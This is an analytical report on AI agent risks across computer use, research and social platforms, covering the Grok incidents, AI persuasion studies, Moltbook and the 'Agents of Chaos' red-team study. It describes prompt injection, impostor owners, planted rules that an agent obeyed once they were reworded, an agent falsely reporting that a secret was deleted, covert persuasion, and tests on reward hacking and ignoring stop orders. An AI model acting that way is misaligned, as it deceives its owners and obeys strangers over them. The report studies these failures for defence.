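In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update, active for about 16 hours, had made Grok too likely to copy the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. The posts contributed to the problem, but the main fault in this case lay in Grok's instructions.

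Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or nearly naked, and it posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying users and later blocked such edits of real people. Here the requests were harmful, and refusing them would have prevented the damage.

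A mistake in the instructions of a platform's own agent can affect every conversation it has. But unlike with the agent that attacked Shambaugh, the public knows whom to blame, and the company can correct all of its own agent's future replies at once.

### How persuasive AI is

AI can now change people's minds in written conversation more effectively than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses, but AI was still more persuasive. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising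 real donations for Save the Children.

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. AI might therefore lose some of its lead on a social network, where posts are short and replies may take hours.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. But participants in these studies were told to have the conversation, while in daily life someone who doesn't want to argue about politics can close the window.

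In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion under conditions closer to normal use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

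If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference as small as 0.034, so the true effect of the covert argument may be zero. The result counts against the fear that a chatbot could change its users' politics by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. The difference was probably small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few chances to argue. Hidden persuasion might work better on a subject that comes up every day, such as what to buy.

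The experiment also leaves out much of what an agent on a social platform can do. Each person talked with only one chatbot, which could not make it look as if hundreds of neighbours agreed. The chatbot also waited for the topic to come up, whereas an agent with an account can raise it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Even a small average effect could matter if it were real and widespread, since one percentage point of 50 million people is 500,000. But rival campaigns can use the same tools, which may cancel out some of the effect.

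So far, there is little sign of such effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, the results should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects, but a weaker one against small effects, which would be hard to separate from everything else that influences an election.

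### The Reddit experiment

The most direct test of AI persuasion on unsuspecting social network users was run without their consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as various people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first inferred the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

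Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because the human commenters chose to reply and some may have put in little effort. The researchers also checked each AI comment before it was posted, so the system was not fully independent.

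The researchers told the moderators about the study only after finishing it. They argued that the risk of such manipulation made the study important, and that they could not have run a realistic test if they had asked for consent. The moderators replied that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that its members had come to talk to other people. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

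The researchers' argument about realism has some merit, since people who know they may be talking to AI may behave differently. But realism did not require the researchers to invent a history of rape or profile people from their old posts. Velez and colleagues also hid their chatbot's purpose, but their participants at least knew they were talking to a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. By that standard, a sound argument from a fake rape survivor is at least partly manipulation, because the reader also gives weight to an experience that never happened.

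### Harm to people who never chose an agent

Unlike most people who lost files to computer-use agents, Shambaugh, Sebo and the members of Change My View had not chosen to run the agents that affected them, and they could not change the agents' instructions or limit their permissions.

Deception can go unnoticed for much longer than a public attack or a flood of emails, which the target usually notices within hours or days. The Reddit accounts posted for four months, and the forum learned the truth because the researchers disclosed it, which a dishonest operator would not have done.

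People can remember what they read in a post even after a platform deletes it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh later published an apology but left the original post online. Other websites and agents may copy a false accusation before anyone corrects it, and people who saw the accusation may never see the correction.

It can also be hard to find out who is responsible. Tang and Saadé note that existing ways of tracing online activity assume a human user behind each action, while an agent may act across several systems long after its operator's last instruction. The operator in Shambaugh's case had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Even a post clearly labelled as AI may not reveal whose agent wrote it, and Shambaugh still does not know the operator's name.

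## Agents that influence one another

When an agent reads a message from another agent, the message becomes part of its prompt. The agent may act on the message, repeat it or save it in its notes, and a third agent may then read the result. Errors, habits and hostile instructions can pass between agents this way without a person seeing any of the messages.

Suppose an agent that looks after a web server posts on a forum for agents that turning off a security check makes a certain error go away. The advice is bad, but the error message does disappear. Other agents with the same error find the tip, turn off their own checks and post that it worked. Each report makes the tip look better supported to the next reader. An attacker could plant the same tip, and it would spread in the same way.

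### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents, R is the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects. It equals the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader acts on it and passes it on. If 50 agents read each message, R is 0.8 when 1.6% of them pass it on and 1.5 when 3% do.

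Starting from 100 affected agents, round n adds 100 × R^n more.

| Newly affected agents | R = 0.8 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1 | 80 | 150 |
| Round 5 | 33 | 759 |
| Round 10 | 11 | 5,767 |
| Total after ten rounds | 457 | 17,100 |

The effect dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Even with R below 1, an effect that starts large can do a lot of harm, because the total number of affected agents approaches the starting number divided by 1 − R. If R is 0.8, an attacker who reaches 5,000 agents directly will eventually affect about 25,000.

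R can't stay above 1 forever. Once half of all agents have picked up the bad tip, half of each message's readers already have it, so an R of 1.5 falls to 0.75. A chain can also die out early by chance. If the number of agents that each one affects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, a chain that starts with a single agent dies out about 42% of the time.

In the model, even a mediocre defence can be worth having. A filter that blocks slightly more than a third of transmissions would lower R from 1.5 to below 1 and stop the growth, although it would do little to protect a single agent from a determined attacker.

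### Moltbook

The largest public example of agents reading one another is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. To join, a person's agent downloaded a set of instruction files. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that Moltbook then gave the agent a key, a secret string of characters that let it post. Many of the agents ran on the OpenClaw software, as did the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

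OpenClaw has a mechanism called the heartbeat that wakes an agent at regular intervals, and the agent can then read new posts and respond. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the interval for checking Moltbook as four hours or more, while The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* gives it as 30 minutes. If each round of spread from agent to agent takes one heartbeat, ten rounds would take at least 40 hours at the longer interval and five hours at the shorter one.

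Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Screenshots of their posts spread worldwide. Then the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database, because the code sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to it. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that the database held about 1.5 million agents' keys, almost 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Fortune (2026) adds that some messages contained credentials for other services, and that the Wiz researchers confirmed they could alter live posts. An attacker could therefore have added instructions to a post that agents were already reading, under the name of a reputable agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and later fixed the flaw.

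### Hostile posts and what agents did with them

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model rated 18.28% of the posts harmful. Most of these (12.88% of all posts) were labeled "manipulative", a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and that the researchers warn may be too broad. The model rated 1.48% of posts malicious, and this figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed those posts by hand. Some advertised a useful-sounding tool whose installation command ran a stranger's code on the computer of the agent's owner. Others offered free access to a language model through a server that could record everything the agent sent.

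In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) searched 2.6 million posts from a longer period, up to mid-April, for 11 patterns of wording typical of prompt injection, and flagged 0.35% of them. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts a day would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one flagged post each day, and a 91% chance within a week. The true rate of prompt injection may be higher or lower, because a search for known wording misses new attacks and can flag posts that only discuss attacks.

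A few accounts can produce a large share of such material. 10a Labs found two posting campaigns on 31 January, probably the work of one operator, that produced 7,179 posts. One campaign published 4,999 of them in one minute. The other imitated system messages to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts. Together, the campaigns account for about a sixth of the posts that 10a Labs rated harmful. Soon afterwards, Moltbook introduced a test to keep out simple scripts, but a person or a language model could solve it.

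10a Labs did not measure whether agents obeyed any of these instructions. The best evidence that some did comes from a field test in which the security company Zenity posted harmless links on Moltbook. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints in over 70 countries followed the links in under a week. Other agents then reposted variations of the posts on their own, so the material passed from agent to agent. In Zenity's laboratory tests, however, agents mostly ignored crude injections, and opening a link is a much smaller step than running a stranger's code. Zenity also did not count how many agents each repost reached, so its results don't give a value for R.

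Li's data suggest that ordinary conversation on Moltbook spreads very little. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Along reply chains, the distinctive features of the original post faded quickly, with a half-life of 0.58 replies in threads that people probably started and 0.72 in threads that agents probably started. At those rates, about 30% to 38% of the features would survive a single reply. But a hostile post can reach thousands of agents directly, without a long reply chain, if it stays at the top of the front page. Zenity found posts that had stayed there for more than 17 days.

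### How much of Moltbook was people

People probably wrote many of the posts that made Moltbook famous. The 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Anyone could tell their agent exactly what to post, or use its key to post directly. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined by using a program to pose as an agent, and nobody seemed to notice.

Li tried to measure this from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3% of accounts, which suggests an autonomous agent, and above 1 for 54.8%, which suggests human influence. The rest fell in between. None of the six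 viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The shutdown offered a partial check. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it afterwards, so accounts with attentive owners should have come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the share among all accounts. Timing is still an imperfect sign of human direction, because an agent that responds selectively can post irregularly and a person can run a spam script on a perfect schedule. Li also found no link between irregular timing and promotional language or other signs of human direction in the posts.

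This correction removes most of the evidence that agents left to themselves develop religions or turn against humanity. The hostile posts are still just as dangerous, because a command that steals an agent's credentials works just as well whether a person or another agent wrote it. The leaked keys were also real. If one person can run 88 accounts, that person can make 88 agents appear to agree, which may persuade other agents as well as people.

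Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the site's two founders joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Posting had already fallen from a peak of 371,085 posts on 9 February to between 12,000 and 35,000 a day, and it did not visibly change when Meta took over. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found tens of thousands of accounts that were active for less than two weeks but only hundreds that lasted three months or more.

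### "Agents of Chaos"

Outsiders can see what agents encounter on Moltbook, but seldom what the agents then do on their owners' computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues could observe this in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026). They ran six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner and its own virtual machine with email, file storage and a command line, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

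The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was running out. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted private information. It refused to give a stranger the owner's Social Security number. When the stranger asked for the emails, Jarvis sent them, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details. It had apparently learned to refuse direct requests for private information, but it did not check whether a harmless-sounding request would reveal the same information.

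Ash also reported success when it had failed. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a fictional password and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its email setup and said the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the only lasting result was that the owner had to set up Ash's email again.

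Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents having no reliable record of whom they serve and what each person may ask for. Without one, agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent. In one test, an impostor changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash was not fooled in a channel where it already knew the impostor's account number, but in a new private channel, without that history, it accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. Agents also lost track of who could read which channel.

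One case shows how such a failure could reach a second agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the group and keep a link to it in memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added a list of banned members and hostile rules disguised as holidays. Ash refused to follow the rules about half the time at first, but complied every time after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the chat server and sent emails meant to trick another agent into shutting down. It also shared the link with Jarvis unprompted. This gave the attack a way to spread, but the researchers do not report that Jarvis obeyed the rules.

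Agents sometimes stopped an attack from spreading. When a researcher asked one to publish disguised instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm, the agent decoded them and refused. It also resisted more than a dozen variations on a related trick. Agents can also pass caution to one another. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, received the same suspicious request to move a file, which Doug refused and Mira carried out. Doug then warned Mira, which said it would refuse in future but didn't record this in its memory files.

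The study shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are, because the researchers only set out to find examples. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly. Many owners may ignore it too, but most of these tricks would not have worked on an agent that only its owner could message.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without any hostile text. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents playing a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

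With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups sometimes favoured one letter even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split. By their third game, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to their history. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As M became more common, choosing it also became the better way to earn points, so the group increasingly chose M.

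The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched to their letter. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% threshold was one committed agent in a group of 48. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

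Critics object that the models may have read about such games in training, so their agreement could be a kind of recall. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the aim was to see how groups of models behave in a standard experiment, and that the groups also showed biases that individual agents lacked. Recall could explain why the agents agreed, but it seems less able to explain a preference for M that appears only after a few games. The objection is stronger against applying the result outside the game, where agents have no familiar pattern to follow.

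### Testing one agent at a time

A developer who tested a single Llama 3.1 agent for a preference between Q and M would have found none, because the preference depended on a history other agents had supplied. Developers could test one agent with many histories, but they would have to guess which histories a group would produce.

Testing an agent on its own can also miss the danger, because the risk depends on how many other agents read what it posts. Suppose a test finds that an agent acts on and passes on 3% of hostile messages. R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, is then 0.3 with ten readers, 1.5 with 50 and 30 with 1,000. The same model could be fairly safe in a small team but start an epidemic on a large forum.

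Groups also create situations that a lone agent would not face. Shapira and colleagues asked Ash and an agent called Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for about an hour, using up their owner's computing budget. On another occasion, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code in the chat so the two could compare code.

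### Why copies fail together

Two agents that use the same model have learned from the same data and have the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. This matters most when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose each of three agents misses 5% of fraudulent payment requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in 8,000. If they are copies that always miss the same ones, all three will miss one in 20, so the second and third checks add nothing.

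A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly judged the email to be a trick. But they checked by asking the Discord account, which a real impostor would have controlled, and then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the warning had been true, both would have trusted the impostor.

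Copies of a model do not always fail together, because they have different notes and histories, and their output is partly random. Doug and Mira, for example, used the same model but responded differently to the request to move a file. Using different models should make shared failures rarer, but some attacks work on more than one model.

Running many copies of one agent also makes the size of a failure less predictable. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 1% chance of falling for an attack, about ten will fall for it. If the agents are identical and all respond in the same way, most attacks will fool none of them, but about one in 100 will fool all 1,000. The average is the same in both cases, but an organisation that can repair ten machines may not be able to repair 1,000 at once.

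### How far laboratory groups resemble real networks

In the naming game, every agent had the same model and an equal chance of meeting every other. Moltbook is much less uniform. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Agents also rarely replied to those who had commented on their posts, and most accounts soon disappeared. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) suggests that the platform may be largely "a thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour.

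These differences probably make shared conventions form more slowly, because the naming game depends on repeated two-way exchanges. But they make broadcasting easier. A hostile message from one of the most-read agents could reach far more readers than one would expect from the average R, while the same message from most other accounts would reach almost nobody.

Real networks of AI agents share some features with human ones. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed more than 4 million Moltbook posts, found that activity was concentrated in a few accounts and that attention to posts faded over time, much as in human communities. But these similarities in overall statistics don't show that agents influence one another as people do. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models a "still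 unreliable methodology", because agents behave inconsistently and have their own biases.

A company that runs dozens of copies of one model on shared files may resemble the laboratory groups more closely than Moltbook does. Its agents have the same weaknesses, interact repeatedly and gain from coordinating, like the agents that left each other messages in OpenAI's hacking test. But they work on real tasks rather than single letters, and a person may step in, so the thresholds from the naming game can't be used to predict how many faulty agents such a company could tolerate.

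## How the risk categories differ between the three settings

The harm a faulty agent does depends on where it works and on the other agents around it. The table compares a typical agent in each setting.

| Question | Computer use | Research | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent change? | Files, settings, accounts and money, within the user's permissions | Data, code and claims that others rely on, and sometimes laboratory equipment | What people read, what they believe and whom they trust |
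| Who suffers first? | The user or the user's employer | Researchers who build on a false result | People who read the posts, receive the messages or are their target |
| How soon does the harm show? | Usually within minutes or days, but a changed setting can go unnoticed until a break-in | Often after months or years | Within hours for an attack or a flood of messages; deception may never come to light |
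| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if a copy exists that the agent could not delete; a data leak is permanent | Partly; a retraction does not correct the work that relied on the result | Rarely; a platform can delete a post, but readers remember it |
| Who can slip in instructions? | Anyone who can write a page, email or file that the agent opens | Authors of the papers, data and code that it reads | Anyone who can reply to the account or message it |
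| What counts as success? | The state the user asked for, such as a tidy disk | A convincing finding or a high score | Replies, sales, votes or followers |

The most important difference between the settings is probably who is harmed first, because that affects whether the person in charge of the agent has a reason to restrict it. A shop owner whose agent deletes the shop's website is harmed directly and will probably give the next agent less access. The maker of the memory supplement loses little when its agent deceives strangers, and may even profit. A laboratory that publishes an agent's false result is somewhere in between, because it may lose its reputation if anyone finds the error, but much of the harm falls on other researchers.

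The settings also differ in how long people have to prevent the harm. A deletion causes harm immediately. A false research result does little harm until someone relies on it, so people may have months to check it, though often nobody does. A deceptive post can mislead people as soon as they read it and may go undetected for months.

Slow discovery also lets a fault repeat. A faulty agent that produces one harmful result a week will produce only one if its owner notices it within a day and repairs the agent, but about 104 if nobody notices for two years.

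An owner can tell good work from bad more easily in some settings than in others, because success means different things in each. After a clean-up task, the shop owner can check whether the live website still works. A wrong research finding can still convince readers, who often lack the time or expertise to verify it. On a social platform, the goal is people's reactions, so an agent that deceives people well may do better than an honest one. The supplement maker could see sales rise without learning that its agent was posing as a retired teacher.

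### An expected-loss comparison

For each task, expected loss is the rate of harmful acts, times the chance that nobody catches the act in time, times the loss an uncaught act causes. All the figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Computer use | Research | Social posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts per task | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that nobody catches the act in time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
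| Cost of an uncaught act | $10,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Expected loss per 1,000 tasks | $5,000 | $20,000 | $1,800 |

Research ranks worst because its agents cause an average of ten uncaught harms per 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.5 for computer-use agents. This difference in frequency outweighs the difference in severity, even though an uncaught accident in computer use does five times as much harm as an uncaught research error. Changing a single assumption can reverse the order.

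| Changed assumption | Computer use | Research | Social posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better checks miss only 4% of research errors | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,800 |
| Backups cut the cost of a computer-use accident to $300 | $150 | $20,000 | $1,800 |
| An uncaught harmful post costs $3,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $27,000 |

Computer use has the highest expected loss of the three settings if there are better checks on research, and the lowest if there are good backups. If each harmful post costs $3,000, social posting goes from the lowest expected loss to the highest.

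Tasks also differ in size. If one agent writes 50 posts in the time another takes to finish one research task, the expected loss under the original figures is $90 for the posts and $20 for the research.

The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose a second reviewer charges $15 per research task and reduces the share of missed errors from 20% to 10%. This prevents an average loss of $10 per task, which is less than the reviewer's fee. The laboratory has even less reason to pay if other people bear most of the loss.

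Money is a poor measure of social harm. If 100,000 people read a harmful post, a cost of $200 values the harm at a fifth of a cent per reader. Valuing it at three cents would give $3,000, enough to rank social posting first among the three settings. Nobody can measure a loss of trust that precisely. An average also hides differences in harm between people, since a post may barely affect most readers but ruin its target's reputation. And if the calculation uses lost earnings, the same injury counts for less when it happens to a poorer person.

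Rare catastrophes make the expected loss hard to estimate. Suppose one computer-use task in a million causes an uncaught disaster that costs $1 billion. This adds $1 million to the expected loss per 1,000 tasks, or 200 times the original figure. If the true rate is one in 100 million, it adds only $10,000. A trial of 1,000 tasks couldn't distinguish the two rates. The calculation also treats one loss of $1 billion as equal to 100,000 losses of $10,000, although a company might survive the smaller losses over many years but not the single large one.

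### How published schemes sort agent risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025 by OWASP, a software security non-profit, sorts ten risks for agents mainly by cause. Four entries cover ways to corrupt what an agent works from: hijacked goals, compromised components, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. Three more are misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and unexpected code execution. The last three are cascading failures, people's misplaced trust in an agent, and "rogue" agents that conceal things or act on their own.

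Sorting risks by cause suits a security team because each cause suggests a fix. But OWASP's list for agents is about protecting the organisation that runs the agent. Its entry on misplaced trust, for example, covers polished explanations that persuade a human operator to approve something harmful. The list has no clear place for an agent that deceives strangers as its operator wished. It remains in use. When OWASP (2026) announced a new list for language-model applications in September, a vice-president at the security company Palo Alto Networks recommended both lists.

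The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, has three broad categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from the widespread use of AI. It covers agents mainly under malfunctions, such as misusing tools and failing to coordinate with other agents. The attack on Scott Shambaugh would be a malfunction if the agent acted alone and malicious use if its operator ordered it, but an investigator may never find out which happened.

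The chapter on loss of control comes closer to sorting risks by setting. It describes three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the danger: criticality (how important the systems it works with are), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (the actions it may take). The chapter gives social media as an example of access. The experts applied these features to scenarios in which nobody can regain control of an AI system, but the features are just as useful for ordinary accidents. The evidence they reviewed predates December 2025, so it excludes the 2026 incidents.

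*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks in several ways, using 20 broad categories and 94 narrower ones. "Risky Agentic Autonomy" groups failures by cause, such as reward hacking or ignoring an order to stop. "AI4Science Safety" is divided by subject, and "Social AI Safety" is defined by behaviour, covering manipulation, deception and flattery. Despite their similar names, these categories match the three settings only loosely. The science tests measure whether a model gives out dangerous knowledge, not whether an agent's findings are true. The social category would include flattery in a private chat as well as a deceptive public account.

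The benchmark's results can vary widely within one broad category. In the autonomy category, GPT-5.2 never cheated in the reward-hacking test but failed every test of whether a model stops when told to, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of those tests. Results can also vary more by subject than by model. When the researchers asked directly for dangerous scientific knowledge, the models' average rates of harmful answers ranged only from about 23% to 27%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 11.7% in chemistry and 63.4% in pharmacy. The pharmacy questions came from only one of the two test sets used for chemistry, which may explain part of the difference.

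*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by three levels of autonomy: agents that reason, agents that act through tools, and groups of agents that work together. The same false belief leads to a wrong answer at the first level, a wrong action at the second and widespread misinformation at the third. The researchers argue that other schemes obscure how a risk grows from one level to the next. Sorting by component, for example, treats an agent's memory and its planning as separate risks, although the worst failures often occur when an error in one causes an error in the other.

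The third level is a society of agents, so a single agent that writes to a million people belongs on the second level, as does one that renames files.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, groups risks by effect into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, gradual changes in society and thinking, and catastrophes. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) then sets priorities by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm.

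By these measures, most accidental deletions are urgent but local, and the recommended response is to contain them quickly. False research results are usually less urgent but can spread widely and accumulate, which calls for long-term monitoring. A deceptive swarm could be both urgent and far-reaching, so developers would need to prepare for it before releasing the agents. The conference gives no numerical thresholds, so two people could classify the same case differently.

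The next table applies the schemes' category descriptions to three failures.

| Scheme | Deleting a live database with a stray credential | Making up a measurement | Posing as a retired teacher to sell a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Abuse of identities and privileges | No clear place | Rogue agent, if the agent chose to do it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malicious use or malfunction, depending on who chose to do it |
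| Tong and colleagues | Negative side effects | False and misleading information | Social AI safety |
| Zhang and colleagues | Acting through tools | Reasoning | Acting through tools |
| World Internet Conference | Critical systems, if the service is important enough | Integrity of information | Integrity of information, or misuse and crime |

None of these schemes has a separate category for social-platform agents. Companies use such lists to decide what to test, so a company could protect its agent against every risk on the OWASP list and still let it deceive the public.

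### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies' policies mostly sort risks by what a model can do. A company defines a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests whether new models reach it. If one does, the company has to add safeguards.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so it would not cover an ordinary deletion, false paper or deceptive post.

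OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts risks by capability and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Since this assumes the right tools and access, even the Critical threshold depends partly on the setting. Google DeepMind's framework also sorts by capability, according to the World Internet Conference.

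These policies leave out some harms by design. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual loss of public trust could be severe but still be excluded because nobody can measure it well.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion entirely, without even making it a research category, the framework's label for less well understood risks. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, including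 those in California and the EU.

Even a threshold for persuasion would leave a gap, because it would measure how convincing one model is, and an operator could do a lot of harm by running an unremarkable model on 10,000 accounts. Such gaps may also carry over into law, since GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

Capability thresholds also depend on a correct estimate of the model's abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

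OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups safeguards by stage instead: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack clearly fall under research, but a private desktop and a public social network both fall under external deployment.

System cards are more specific about where an agent works. Anthropic's September card reports separate prompt-injection results for coding, browsing and using a graphical interface. All three are forms of computer use, so the results tell us little about how an agent would behave with its own social media account.

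### When one agent does all three

Sorting risks by setting may seem out of date now that a single general agent can do all three kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 67 agents from December 2024, most of which specialised in computer use or software engineering. OpenClaw agents now read email, run commands and post in public, and the one that attacked Shambaugh was assigned to fix scientific software. Risks in different settings can also share a cause. For example, training that rewards tricks can lead an agent to fake a software test or a measurement. A developer who trains one model for every use therefore has a good reason to sort risks by cause.

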